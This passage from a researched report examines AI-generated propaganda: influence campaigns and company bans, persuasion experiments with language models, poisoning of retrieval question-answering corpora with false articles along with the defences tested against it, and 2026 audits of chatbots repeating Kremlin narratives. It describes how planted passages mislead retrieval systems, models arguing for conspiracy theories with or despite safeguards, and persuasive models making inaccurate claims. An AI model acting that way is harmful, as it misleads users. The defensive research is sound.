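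However, monitoring usually detects campaigns late. By the time OpenAI announced the bans, the invented journalists' articles had been appearing for 15 months. A ban also doesn't remove published text, and the posts on Daily Kos were still up when NPR reported on them. OpenAI does not allow access from Russia, but the operators connected through VPNs, services that hide a user's location.

Banned users can come back or switch to another company's tools. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes bans on accounts used by an operation that the company had exposed a year earlier. The operators had also been making videos with other companies' AI tools, which OpenAI could not control. Sharing information between companies helps with this. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers influence operations among the misuse the company disrupted between December 2025 and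 August 2026, and Anthropic passes intelligence to authorities and other companies where it considers this appropriate. DiResta's *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (2026) mentions that a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, a Russian state outlet, used Anthropic's Claude to churn out articles.

AI companies can't monitor a model running on a propagandist's own computer. The notice on DC Weekly in 2023 named an OpenAI model, while Insikt Group assessed in 2025 that CopyCop hosted its own. If both are right and the sites belong to one network, it moved out of AI companies' view within two years, for whatever reason. Investigators then had only the websites and, eventually, a hack as sources of evidence. Notes that leak into articles are useful evidence, but they depend on operators publishing articles that nobody has read.

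Monitoring is probably still worthwhile, because hosted models are convenient and these operators kept using them, even for routine tasks such as office reports. But the number of banned accounts is a poor guide to how many campaigns go unnoticed, and monitoring requires companies to inspect users' conversations, including those of people with good reasons for privacy.

### Mostly rewriting

None of these campaigns mainly used a model as in the CTRLGEN setting, where the user gives it a false claim and asks for an article. DC Weekly and CopyCop were closer to REVISE, which starts from a real article. But REVISE inserts a chosen falsehood and leaves most of the text alone, while these sites generally kept the facts and changed the wording and slant. In Pellworth, a report that the council had closed the bridge for repairs might become one that the council, obsessed with foreign affairs, had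 let the bridge decay. Such an article is propaganda, but it is controlled generation only if the prompt fixes a false claim in advance.

Rewriting real news suits a fake newspaper, which needs dozens of stories a day so that an invented one doesn't stand out. Real news also supplies names, events and quotations that readers can confirm elsewhere. The Social Research Center used real researchers to meet a similar need. Other fronts did less original work. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described expert community based in Israel. When OpenAI later described Dark Clark, it contrasted the center's mostly original output with that of another Russia-linked "think tank" it had recently exposed.

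Of these cases, Dark Clark's forged documents and audio scripts come closest to controlled generation, because the operators chose the false claim and the model wrote text to support it, though usually not as a news article. The operators needed few such texts, since a single recording could provoke a government denial.

The evidence may understate how often campaigns generate articles from a bare claim. Wack and colleagues recognised DC Weekly's rewrites partly because they could find the originals, and an article generated from a bare claim has no original. Companies also choose which cases to publish. Still, refusals are poorly suited to stopping the rewriting that investigators have documented, because asking for a news report in a more cynical tone is an ordinary editing request. The ChatGPT of 2023 refused none of Chen and Shu's requests to reword or expand a misleading text.

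## Whether generated propaganda persuades readers

Someone who reads a generated article claiming that the Pellworth baker invented the teaspoon may find it credible, agree with the claim, still believe it a month later, and act on it by repeating the story or visiting the museum. These four outcomes are separate. A reader may admire the writing but reject the claim, or partly believe it despite distrusting the website. Experiments with generated articles have mostly measured credibility and agreement. The better evidence on lasting belief and action comes from people who talked with a chatbot, which, unlike an article, can answer their objections.

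### GPT-3 against real propaganda

Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024), in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, surveyed 8,221 American adults in December 2021, so they tested GPT-3, a model that is now several generations old. They started with six short articles that journalists or researchers had traced to covert campaigns, probably backed by Iran or Russia. For each topic, they gave GPT-3 one or two sentences with the original article's main point, plus three propaganda articles on unrelated subjects as examples, which were used in place of the written instructions a newer model would get. GPT-3 wrote three articles per topic, and the researchers discarded only those that were too long or too short.

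They also summed up each original article in a one-sentence thesis. One thesis was that Saudi Arabia had committed to help fund the wall on the US–Mexico border. Respondents first rated the theses for four of the six topics without reading anything about them, and these ratings served as the control data. Respondents then read an article on each of the other two topics and rated those theses.

| What respondents read | Share who agreed with the thesis |
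|---|---|
| No article | 24.4% |
| GPT-3's articles, all 18 | 43.5% |
| GPT-3's articles, without two that never made the claim | 45.6% |
| GPT-3's articles from an edited prompt | 46.4% |
| The original propaganda | 47.4% |
| The best of three GPT-3 articles per topic, from an edited prompt | 52.7% |

GPT-3's unselected articles were slightly less persuasive than the original propaganda. After a person removed the two that didn't make the intended point, the difference was no longer statistically significant. Editing the prompt worked about as well. The researchers replaced the excerpt from the original article with their own clearly worded thesis and corrected typos and grammatical errors in the example articles.

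The 52.7% figure probably overstates how persuasive a human and machine working together would be. It averages the articles that persuaded respondents most, and selecting articles by their results favors lucky ones as well as good ones. A propagandist would have to choose articles before seeing any survey results.

Readers found GPT-3's articles at least as trustworthy and well written as the original propaganda, but only 38.7% considered the originals trustworthy. Since 47.4% agreed with the originals' thesis, some people agreed with an article they didn't trust, though many of them may have held the view already. Perceived credibility can also change without much change in agreement. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) describes an experiment in which labeling a news article on universal basic income lowered its perceived accuracy but had limited broader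 effects.

### What a gain over no article means

The rise from 24.4% to 43.5% means that about 19 more readers in every hundred agreed. Some people in the control group agreed anyway, so it also helps to calculate the share of the remaining people whom the article won over:

$$\frac{43.5 - 24.4}{100 - 24.4} \approx 0.25$$

This is about one in four, assuming the article put nobody off. The same calculation for the original propaganda gives 0.30.

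These effects are large, but they are measured against reading nothing. Few Americans have a settled view on whether sanctions help their government control European businesses. If they read an article asserting that sanctions do and answer a question about it minutes later, many will probably agree, whoever wrote it. The gain therefore shows that the articles conveyed their claim to readers who had heard no reply. Comparing the model's articles with human-written ones shows what the model contributed, and its articles were equally persuasive or slightly less so. They are still useful to a propagandist because they took far less work.

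Respondents who agreed with a thesis were not necessarily deceived. Goldstein and colleagues describe only some of the theses as false or debatable, so some respondents may have moved toward something partly true. The survey also does not measure whether anyone kept the belief. The researchers told respondents at the end that the articles came from propaganda sources and might contain false information. This disclosure is ethically necessary, but it makes lasting belief in a falsehood very hard to study.

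Later work has not overturned the main result. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that AI-generated content influences beliefs at least as well as non-expert humans do, and that static AI-generated text can be as persuasive as text by human experts. The DC Weekly survey likewise found no measurable loss of persuasiveness after the site switched to AI.

### One claim in many wordings

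A campaign seldom relies on a single article. Dash, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied the effect of seeing a claim repeatedly in *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale*. They started with posts from two American disinformation campaigns, one about a stolen election and one about COVID-19, which had copied the posts across many accounts. They then used a ChatGPT model to paraphrase the posts, much as in the REIT setting. The paraphrases used a 44% more varied vocabulary and kept most of the original meaning.

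The researchers showed 1,200 people the identical posts, the paraphrased posts or unrelated control posts. Neither kind of repetition significantly raised belief in the exact claim, a related claim or the broader story. Only the paraphrases significantly raised people's estimates of how much of the public accepted the story (P = 0.022, compared with P = 0.112 for the identical posts). But the two groups did not differ significantly (P = 0.487), so the experiment doesn't establish that paraphrasing works better than copying. Identical posts made people less willing to share such a post, perhaps because the posts looked like a campaign, while paraphrases had little effect on willingness to share.

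The paraphrases raised belief more among Republicans, who were already more inclined to believe the claims, than among Democrats. The researchers had not planned this analysis, and the result was barely statistically significant (P = 0.046).

Dash and colleagues had expected an effect on belief, because earlier research shows that repetition makes statements seem truer. They point out that repetition works best for statements whose truth people are unsure of, and most participants had already rejected these two notorious stories. Twenty posts about an obscure claim, such as the one about the Pellworth baker, might therefore have a larger effect, but the experiment didn't test any obscure claims.

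### Conversation, facts and accuracy

The largest study of persuasion by language models, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), mostly tests conversation but also compares it with static text. Its 76,977 participants, all British adults, either discussed political issues with one of 19 models, for nine minutes on average, or read a 200-word message written by a model. They rated their agreement with a political opinion from 0 to 100.

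Conversation was 41% more persuasive than the message with GPT-4o and 52% more with GPT-4.5. The published differences imply that a message moved the average reader by about 7 points on a scale of agreement, and a conversation by about 10. These points can't be compared with GPT-3's 19 percentage points, which refer to a share of people. A month later, 36 to 42% of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained. A single follow-up can't show whether the effect had levelled off or was still fading, and the figure applies to conversation, not to articles.

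The models were most persuasive when they made many checkable claims. Each additional claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion, and prompting for facts and evidence worked better than prompting for storytelling or moral appeals. Tailoring the argument to the individual never added more than one point. A small open-weight model was as persuasive as a much larger commercial one after extra training aimed at persuasion.

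More persuasive models were also less accurate. One version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time when asked to argue from information, compared with 78% under other prompts. In the conditions estimated to be most persuasive, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, nearly double the average. Telling a model to fabricate information made it less accurate but no more persuasive, so the falsehoods may have been a by-product of making so many claims.

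### Arguing for conspiracy theories

A predetermined false claim may lack the supporting facts that opinions on British politics usually have, so experiments with conspiracy theories are a closer match. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A model then argued for or against it.

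In an experiment with 1,092 participants, researchers removed a language model's safeguards and had it argue for or against a theory. Average belief in the theory rose by 13.6 points out of 100 when the model argued for it and fell by 12.1 when the model argued against it. The ordinary version of the model had similar effects on another 814 people. Arguing for the truth was therefore no more persuasive on average, although it produced very large changes in belief more often. Sixteen percent of the people who heard the case against their theory moved at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it.

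The researchers then told the ordinary model to use only accurate arguments. It raised belief by just 4.6 points but lowered belief about as much as before. This seems to conflict with the British finding that fabrication added nothing, but a model can find far more true material to defend a tax policy than to argue that the moon landing was faked. In some conversations, the model began presenting accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. It could still mislead people by selecting facts, as a slanted rewrite does.

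Corrections worked well. In the first experiment, when another conversation immediately rebutted the model's false claims, participants ended up 5.8 points below where they had started. But propagandists don't supply corrections, and readers may never see a fact-check from someone else. A fact-check that arrives a week later may also be less effective.

In the last experiment, three of four newer models raised belief by 16 to 23 points despite their standard safeguards. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories it had been told to support, and belief fell by 14 points.

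### From belief to action

Participants in that experiment also wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and rated how likely they were to share it. Hearing the case against the theory cut the proportion who would post in its favour by 23.9 percentage points, while hearing the case for it raised that proportion by less than 9 points with any model, and none of the increases was statistically significant. Costello and colleagues think people are more careful about what they say in public than about what they believe. They doubt that participants were just trying to please the researchers, since that should have raised both belief and willingness to post.

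In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues had models talk with 14,779 British adults about real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Participants were more likely to sign than people who had chatted about something neutral, by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other. Signing required entering a name and email address on a separate website.

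The versions of the conversation that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Arguing from information changed attitudes the most but was the least effective of eight ways to get a signature, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points. The correlation between the two effects was close to zero, but 15 conditions in one experiment and eight in the other are too few to rule out a moderate link. The conversations changed the minds of people who had not supported the cause, but got signatures mainly from people who already did. A propagandist who wants action may therefore do better to target people who already agree than to try to persuade others.

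These results don't transfer directly to articles, because the petitions were for genuine causes, signing one takes little effort, and the researchers paid people to sit through the conversation.

### Is the shortage one of text or of readers?

If a generated article persuades one in four of the readers who didn't already agree with it, its total effect depends on how many people read it. Researchers disagree about whether lowering the cost of producing propaganda changes how many people read it.

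Some researchers think that writing used to limit propagandists and that language models have removed this limit. Goldstein and colleagues argue that propagandists who don't know the target language can now produce many differently worded articles on one theme, and can spend the savings on fake accounts and websites. DC Weekly's output more than doubled after it adopted AI, which supports their argument. Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026) are more sceptical. In *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, they expect durable changes in public opinion to remain difficult, but think AI will matter most where it makes production and monitoring easier for groups with few resources. Propagandists also use models to plan campaigns. According to DiResta, Iranian state propagandists had Claude draft the doctrine for their influence campaigns. She accepts that AI can improve the quantity and quality of such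 campaigns, but treats their effect on public opinion as an open question.

*How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy* (2025) compares coordinated AI agents to the printing press, broadcasting and social media, all of which reshaped political power. The comparison is weaker for a model that only writes articles, because it doesn't change who can reach an audience the way those technologies did.

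The opposing argument is that false stories were already plentiful, and producing more of them doesn't give people more time to read. Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded?*, point out that the average internet user sees very little misinformation even though it is free and easy to find. A small, active group consumes most of it, and these people differ from others in their low trust in institutions or strong partisanship, not in their access to it. Because reliable content is so much more common, the appeal of misinformation would have to grow 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable content to shift the balance toward misinformation.

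*For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that the number of people persuaded is the number who see a message multiplied by the share it persuades, and that audience size varies far more than the share. An article that persuades 25% of 1,000 undecided readers persuades 250 people. Raising the rate to 30%, the rate for the original propaganda in the GPT-3 experiment, would persuade 50 more. Keeping the rate at 25% but reaching 100,000 such readers would persuade 24,750 more.

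Field evidence also suggests that distribution matters. *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026) is an interview with Darren Linvill and Patrick Warren about 11 false stories that Storm-1516 planted about President Zelensky's supposed luxury purchases. Each story involved a distinctive word, such as "Cartier", that people had hardly ever used in connection with him. By counting posts on X that contained both that word and his name, the researchers estimated that a story made up about 8% of all discussion of Zelensky, on average, in the week after it appeared. The 11 stories appeared over a year and a half, which is a small volume of text. They spread because the operation's influencers brought them to communities inclined to believe them.

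The 8% measures attention, and a post that mocks or refutes a story counts as much as one that repeats it. Linvill argues that attention is the campaign's goal, partly because policymakers may mistake what people are talking about for what they believe. If he is right, none of the four outcomes fully measures the campaign's success.

The argument from demand has weaknesses. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that they rely mostly on evidence from wealthy democracies. Falsehoods about national politics may be plentiful while there are none about a small town's bridge, so production may still limit propaganda about local matters and in languages with few writers. AI tools may also supply some of the missing trust and distribution. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* describes how Google's and Microsoft's tools repeated falsehoods from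 a fake video about a Senate candidate in Texas in October 2026.

On present evidence, distribution looks like the tighter limit for established operations such as Storm-1516, and production for small ones. A direct test would measure how a campaign's audience responds when its output grows. Suppose $A$ is the number of articles, $R$ is the number of times people (not bots) read them, and spending on distribution stays the same:

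$$R \propto A^{\varepsilon}$$

If $\varepsilon$, the elasticity of readership with respect to the number of articles, is 1, doubling the articles doubles readership, which means that writing was the constraint. If it is 0, the same amount of reading is spread over more articles. DC Weekly's daily output grew 2.4-fold after it switched to AI, so its readership should have grown 2.4-fold if $\varepsilon$ is 1, by about a quarter if it is 0.25, and not at all if it is 0. Estimating $\varepsilon$ would take visit counts from before and after the switch, both for DC Weekly and for similar sites that didn't adopt AI, because a war or an election raises traffic everywhere. If the operators put the money they saved on writing into promotion, researchers would have to compare audience per dollar instead.

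People can read propaganda without believing it. A platform about to remove a campaign's posts could remove them for a random half of users some weeks before the other users, then survey both groups. This would measure how much the campaign affected people's beliefs amid everything else they read, though the platform would have to justify leaving known propaganda up for the other half.

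## False articles in question-answering systems, and three defences

An article that hardly anyone reads can still spread a claim if a question-answering system repeats the claim in its answers. In such a system, a retriever searches a large collection of documents, the corpus, for the passages that best match a question. A reader, usually a language model, then writes an answer from those passages. Chatbots that search the web work this way, with a search engine as the retriever.

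If someone asks such a system when the Pellworth bridge opened, a false article that gives the year as 1862 matches the question very well. The retriever ranks passages by relevance, and the reader answers from whatever it receives, so neither checks whether the article is true.

### One false document per question

In *On the Risk of Misinformation Pollution with Large Language Models*, Pan and colleagues measured the damage from corpus pollution, the addition of false documents to such a collection. They tested four systems, pairing each of two retrievers with each of two readers. BM25, the older retriever, scores a passage by the words it shares with the question and gives rare words more weight, so "Pellworth" counts for far more than "opened". Dense Passage Retriever (DPR) turns the question and each passage into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, so it can match a question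 about a bridge to a passage about a river crossing. The readers were Fusion-in-Decoder (FiD), a model trained to answer from many passages at once, which received 100 passages, and GPT-3.5, which received ten.

The researchers used 1,500 questions answerable from Wikipedia and 1,534 questions about COVID-19 news from 2020. The two corpora held 21 million and 3.3 million passages, respectively, of about 100 words each. The researchers added one fake document per question and tested each of the four prompting settings separately. The fakes never made up more than about 0.1% of a corpus, but this share understates the pollution because every test question had a fake written specifically for it.

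The scores below are exact-match accuracy, the percentage of answers that match an accepted answer.

| Retriever and reader | Questions | Clean corpus | With CTRLGEN articles | With REIT restatements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPR, FiD | Wikipedia | 49.73 | 42.27 | 30.53 |
| DPR, FiD | COVID-19 news | 23.60 | 15.65 | 11.73 |
| BM25, FiD | Wikipedia | 41.20 | 32.87 | 14.60 |
| BM25, FiD | COVID-19 news | 29.01 | 13.47 | 9.07 |
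| DPR, GPT-3.5 | Wikipedia | 37.13 | 30.07 | 23.67 |
| DPR, GPT-3.5 | COVID-19 news | 20.47 | 13.75 | 9.32 |
| BM25, GPT-3.5 | Wikipedia | 28.20 | 22.60 | 3.53 |
| BM25, GPT-3.5 | COVID-19 news | 32.59 | 13.40 | 8.60 |

Articles written to support a false answer (CTRLGEN) cut accuracy by 14% to 59%. The paper's headline figure, a fall of up to 87%, comes from the restatements (REIT) with only one combination, BM25 and GPT-3.5 on the Wikipedia questions. Exact match also shows only that an answer was wrong, not that it was the planted one.

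The supporting articles cut accuracy by 33% to 59% on the news questions, but by only 14% to 20% on the Wikipedia questions. Pan and colleagues attribute the difference to scarcer evidence for the news questions. The top 100 passages that DPR retrieved from the clean corpus included the right answer for 83% of the Wikipedia questions, but for only 58% of the news questions. The first passage with the right answer also ranked lower for news, at about 18th on average, compared with 8th for Wikipedia.

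### Why crude text can mislead a machine more

In every row of the table, ten restatements of one sentence did more damage than the articles, although almost anyone would find them odd. This is partly because BM25 retrieved them more often: a restatement reached the top ten passages for 97% of the Wikipedia questions, compared with 29% for a CTRLGEN article. BM25 ranks passages higher when they share more words with the question, and a restatement contains little besides the question and its answer.

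The restatements also had a stronger effect on the reader. With DPR, the two kinds of text reached the top ten about equally often, for 49% and 50% of the Wikipedia questions, but GPT-3.5 lost 13.5 points of accuracy to the restatements and only 7.1 to the articles. If all the loss fell on questions with a fake in the top ten, accuracy on those questions dropped by about 28 points with restatements and 14 with articles. A list of restatements keeps repeating the claim, whereas an article surrounds it with background. Developers had trained these readers to extract answers from sources assumed to be reliable, so the readers had not learned to treat repetition as a warning sign. The restatements also filled about two passages per question, and the articles just over one, which may explain some of the difference.

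Pan and colleagues expected people to spot the restatements more easily. That seems likely, but they tested people only on CTRLGEN articles, which three students could barely distinguish from Wikipedia passages (57% accuracy, against 50% for guessing).

### Filtering passages with a detector

One defence is to remove false passages before the reader receives them. Pan and colleagues trained a small language model on 12,000 passages to recognise machine-generated ones and tested it on another 3,000. They used AUROC to measure how well it ranked machine-generated passages above human-written ones. A perfect detector scores 100 and guessing scores 50.

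When the training passages came from the same experiment as the test passages, the detector scored 99.7 on CTRLGEN articles, 99.8 on restatements and 91.4 on REVISE articles, which keep most of a human-written original. The researchers then trained it on a different collection, GPT-3's continuations of Wikipedia topics, which they picked for its similar genre, subjects and length. The scores fell to 64.8, 52.6 and 50.7. These lower scores are more realistic, because a defender seldom knows which model a propagandist uses or has thousands of samples of its output.

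Even a perfect detector of this kind would remove an accurate article about the bridge if a model had helped write it, and would keep a false one that a person had written without a model.

Some newer filters compare the retrieved passages with one another instead. In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) tested several defences using false passages from a published attack on question-answering systems. When they added one false passage, a detector that looked for unusual retrieval scores caught 59 of 60 cases in which the system repeated the planted answer. With five false passages, it caught none. The answering model received only five passages in total, so when most of them were false, the false ones no longer stood out.

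High detection scores also call for some caution. Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, reviewed 21 published evaluations of defences and found that results depended heavily on how the researchers constructed their false passages. Twelve of the evaluations did not report how often the defence wrongly removed genuine passages at the threshold it used.

### Warning the reader

A much easier defence is to warn the reader that some passages may be misleading. Pan and colleagues wrote five such warnings for GPT-3.5, tested them on a sample of 300 questions, and averaged the results. Accuracy rose from 30.07% to 32.53% with CTRLGEN articles, fell from 27.33% to 25.47% with REVISE articles, and stayed at 23.67% with restatements. The standard error of a score near 30% on a sample this size is about 2.6 points, so both changes could be due to chance.

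The warning did worse in a newer test. Dahal and Xiong gave Llama 3, a 2024 model, 100 questions from each of two collections and added one false passage per question. A language model judged whether each answer endorsed the planted claim. Telling Llama 3 to be cautious about unreliable evidence raised endorsement from 35% to 61% on one collection and from 42% to 55% on the other. Dahal and Xiong don't establish why, but a general warning doesn't identify the false passage, so Llama 3 may have discounted the true ones instead. The test is worth repeating on current models, which follow instructions better.

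### Taking a vote

The third defence of Pan and colleagues limits how many answers a false passage can influence. Their software divides the retrieved passages into $k$ groups by relevance and has a reader answer from each group separately. If the answers are $a_1, \dots, a_k$, the system returns the most common one:

$$a_v = \operatorname*{argmax}_{a_j} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathbb{I}(a_i = a_j)$$

The indicator $\mathbb{I}$ equals 1 if two answers are the same and 0 otherwise, so the sum counts the votes for each answer.

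Suppose the retriever finds ten passages about the Pellworth bridge, which opened in 1887, and the software puts them into five pairs. Two passages falsely give the year as 1862, and because both are highly relevant, they land in the same pair. The reader for that pair answers 1862, the other four answer 1887, and the vote gives the right year. Now suppose four passages are false, spread over three pairs, and a reader answers 1862 whenever its pair includes one. The vote goes to 1862 by three to two, although six of the ten passages are true.

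The winning answer doesn't need a majority. If the true passages are vague about the date and three readers guess 1885, 1887 and 1890, two votes for 1862 are enough to win.

More generally, suppose each of five readers independently gives the planted answer with probability $q$, and otherwise gives the true one. The chance that the vote goes wrong is

$$\sum_{i=3}^{5} \binom{5}{i} q^i (1-q)^{5-i}$$

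This is about 6% if $q$ is 0.2 but 68% if $q$ is 0.6. Voting therefore reduces errors when most groups are sound and increases them when most are polluted. (Real readers aren't independent, since they share a model and its blind spots.)

In the experiment, voting helped in every setting:

| False documents | No defence | Warning | Vote | Share of the loss the vote recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
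| CTRLGEN | 30.07 | 32.53 | 33.33 | 46% |
| REVISE | 27.33 | 25.47 | 30.67 | 34% |
| REIT | 23.67 | 23.67 | 29.00 | 40% |

The last column divides the gain by the accuracy lost to pollution. For CTRLGEN, this is (33.33 − 30.07) / (37.13 − 30.07), where 37.13 is the score on the clean corpus. That clean score is for GPT-3.5 with ten passages from DPR, although the paper's caption for these results gives the baseline as FiD with 50 passages. GPT-3.5 is the appropriate comparison because the scores without a defence are identical to those reported for that system elsewhere in the paper.

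The recovery figures are rough. Pan and colleagues did not report how voting performs on a clean corpus, where splitting up the passages might help or hurt. They also chose the best of several configurations, which used five readers with ten passages each. All three voting scores equal whole numbers of questions out of 300, which suggests that they come from the same small sample as the warnings. Using five readers also takes about five times as much computation as using one.

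The vote drew on 50 passages instead of ten, but the extra passages probably don't explain its success. When the researchers gave a single reader more passages to dilute the false ones, accuracy under pollution barely improved and sometimes got worse. Readers tend to rely on a few highly relevant passages, however many they receive.

### Better ways to count

The formula treats "1887" and "in the year 1887" as different answers, which is a serious problem for anything longer than a date. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) count keywords instead in their system RobustRAG, described in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*. RobustRAG also answers from separate groups of passages, then extracts the keywords from each answer, keeps those that several answers share, and has the model write a final answer from them. Each answer can contribute a keyword only once, so repeating a keyword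 within a false passage doesn't raise its count. If the system reads six passages in three pairs and one passage is false, that passage can affect only one of the three answers.

This limit let Xiang and colleagues prove mathematically that some answers would stay correct whatever an attacker wrote in a bounded number of passages. On one set of news questions, RobustRAG answered 71% correctly without an attack, and the guarantee covered 38% of the questions. They mostly tested one false passage in ten. They also note that no method can succeed from the passages alone unless the useful true ones outnumber the false ones, since a person with the same passages couldn't work out the answer either.

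*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) looks for the largest set of passages that don't contradict one another. The model answers the question from each passage alone, and a second model checks every pair of answers for contradictions. If two sets are equally large, the system prefers the one with higher-ranked passages. Suppose passages 1, 2 and 3 say the bridge opened in 1887 and passages 4 and 5 say 1862. The system keeps the first three and writes its answer from their full text, so little information is lost. On questions without an attack, the method scored 60%, compared with 46.4% for RobustRAG and 56.2% for an undefended system, all with the same small model. The preference for higher-ranked passages depends on a good search-engine rank being hard for a propagandist to get, which is less true of subjects that few sites cover. The main tests used passages containing hidden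 commands to the model, not false articles, though the researchers report similar trends for false statements.

Dahal and Xiong tested a version of RobustRAG's keyword count. With one false passage, it cut endorsement of the planted answer from 42% to 20% on questions from the collection Pan and colleagues used. It did not clearly improve results on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one passage, possibly because the grouping separated facts that belonged together. With five false passages, the system endorsed the planted answer 57% of the time on one collection and 71% on the other, much as the voting arithmetic predicts.

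Another defence, TrustRAG, worked better. It filters suspicious passages and then tries to resolve the remaining conflicts, and it kept endorsement at or below about 12% in every condition. The usual scoring method can make TrustRAG look useless because any answer that contains the planted claim counts as bad, even if the answer rejects the claim. By that count, TrustRAG prevented 20 bad answers and introduced 20 new ones on HotpotQA with one false passage. Dahal and Xiong read all 40 and found that 14 of the new ones mentioned the claim only to question or reject it.

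A system that rarely endorses false claims may still not give useful answers, since one that refused every question would never repeat a falsehood. *PRA-RAG* (2026), which proposes another way of combining passages, therefore requires accuracy to stay above a chosen minimum. Defences can also require much more computation. *RAGuard* (2026) eliminated the measured attacks on its main set of questions, but it runs the model 11 times for a question with ten passages, and its developers had yet to test it against the field's standard attacks.

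### Two audits of chatbots in 2026

The experiments so far used polluted collections that researchers had built. Audits of working chatbots use the open web, which propagandists have polluted, and the audits' results seem to contradict each other.

The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (October 2026) covers Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large. Each model gave 128 answers to questions about false or contested claims from Kremlin-aligned sites. Claude repeated the claim in 70% of its answers and Mistral in 71%.

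NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, published in August 2026, is much more favourable. NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, asked six popular chatbots 30 questions about 15 false narratives from Russia, China and Iran. The chatbots debunked the narratives about three quarters of the time and failed less often than traditional search engines, but the AI summaries above search results did worse than both.

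Some of the gap comes from scoring. The Global Disinformation Index counted a claim as repeated even if the chatbot named the source and warned that nobody had confirmed it. Claude flagged or contradicted the claim in 60% of the answers that repeated it, and Mistral in 20%. The claim therefore appeared unchallenged in about 28% of all Claude's relevant answers and 57% of Mistral's. By this rough measure, Claude's result is close to NPR's average, although NPR required more than a caveat to count an answer as a debunking. NPR didn't test Mistral.

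The choice of questions matters at least as much. NPR asked about narratives prominent enough that NewsGuard had fact-checked each one. For example, after Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery in June 2026, Kremlin-aligned outlets blamed Ukraine. When asked why Ukraine had bombed it, all six chatbots corrected the question. They could find accurate reporting because the shelling was a real event.

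The Global Disinformation Index chose to ask about data voids, topics that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream media hardly cover. One question was whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. It hadn't, but newspapers rarely report that a village hasn't been captured, so most of what a search could find was the false claim. Mistral's eight answers ranged from saying there was no evidence for the claim to presenting it as fact. Claude attributed the claim to Russia's Ministry of Defence and said it had found no independent confirmation.

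Suppose a chatbot fails on 10% of well-covered questions and 60% of questions in data voids. If a share $s$ of an audit's questions concern data voids, the overall failure rate is

$$E = 0.1(1-s) + 0.6s$$

An audit of the same chatbot would report 60% if it contained only such questions, and 15% if they made up a tenth of the total. (The rates are invented.) Neither number measures how often ordinary users get a false answer, because outsiders don't know $s$ for real conversations. Google made a similar objection to NPR, calling its questions rare and unrepresentative of normal use.

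### Topics with little reliable coverage

An earlier audit compared both kinds of question. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) asked four chatbots 13 questions, repeatedly and from two countries, and collected 416 answers. Of these, 5% supported the false claim. NewsGuard had reported 33% a month earlier for claims from the same source, the Kremlin-linked Pravda network of websites. The chatbots cited Pravda sites in 34 answers, nearly all to narrow questions about details that mainstream outlets had not covered. They almost never cited these sites when asked about broad claims that the press had widely debunked.

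Alyukov and colleagues conclude that gaps in reliable information, or "data voids", explain these citations better than "LLM grooming", the deliberate flooding of the web with text meant for language models. This contrast seems too sharp, because flooding works best where nobody else has written anything, and they acknowledge that someone can create a data void on purpose, for instance by inventing an event. Their evidence does show that volume alone achieves little against well-covered facts. It also suggests that a false article about the Pellworth bridge would be more dangerous in a chatbot than one about a famous bridge, for the same reason that the fake COVID-19 articles did more damage than the fake Wikipedia ones.

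Other audits fall between these extremes. The British think tank Demos tested five models on 50 lurid claims from a sanctioned Russian organisation that poses as a human rights group. According to Nilsson-Julien, in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*, the models rejected or debunked the claims in 52% of answers, endorsed them or treated them as legitimate in 16.6%, and discussed the subject without revealing the organisation's background in 30.9%. OpenAI objected that Demos had tested a model that has since been retired and was never the public version of ChatGPT.

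Coverage also varies by language and country. For *How AI models have become a new tool for disinformation in Armenia*, Hovhannisyan, Vardanyan and Grigoryan (2026) asked four chatbots in three languages whether internationally famous artists had criticised Armenia's prime minister. Eleven of the 24 answers were yes, although the journalists could not find any such criticism. Fake videos of two rock singers had spread the idea some months earlier.

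Models also differ in how well they resist propaganda. The Decoder's *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models?* describes an Estonian benchmark of 60 models in which Anthropic's Claude models ranked highest and Mistral's ranked in the bottom third. A Claude model graded the answers, which might have favoured other Claude models, but disinformation experts had checked its grading, and the ranking agrees with the Global Disinformation Index's comparison.

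### Blocking sites and filling gaps

None of the voting methods can help much in a data void, since they all need true passages to outnumber false ones. An alternative is to block known propaganda sites. The Global Disinformation Index tried this on Claude with a list of 191 sites. Those sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers without the list and for only one with it. But the number of answers that agreed with the false claim hardly changed, from 10 without the list to 13 with it. The sample is small, and the claims may have reached Claude through sites that weren't on the list. Blocking a source also doesn't fill the data void, and the model still has to give an answer.

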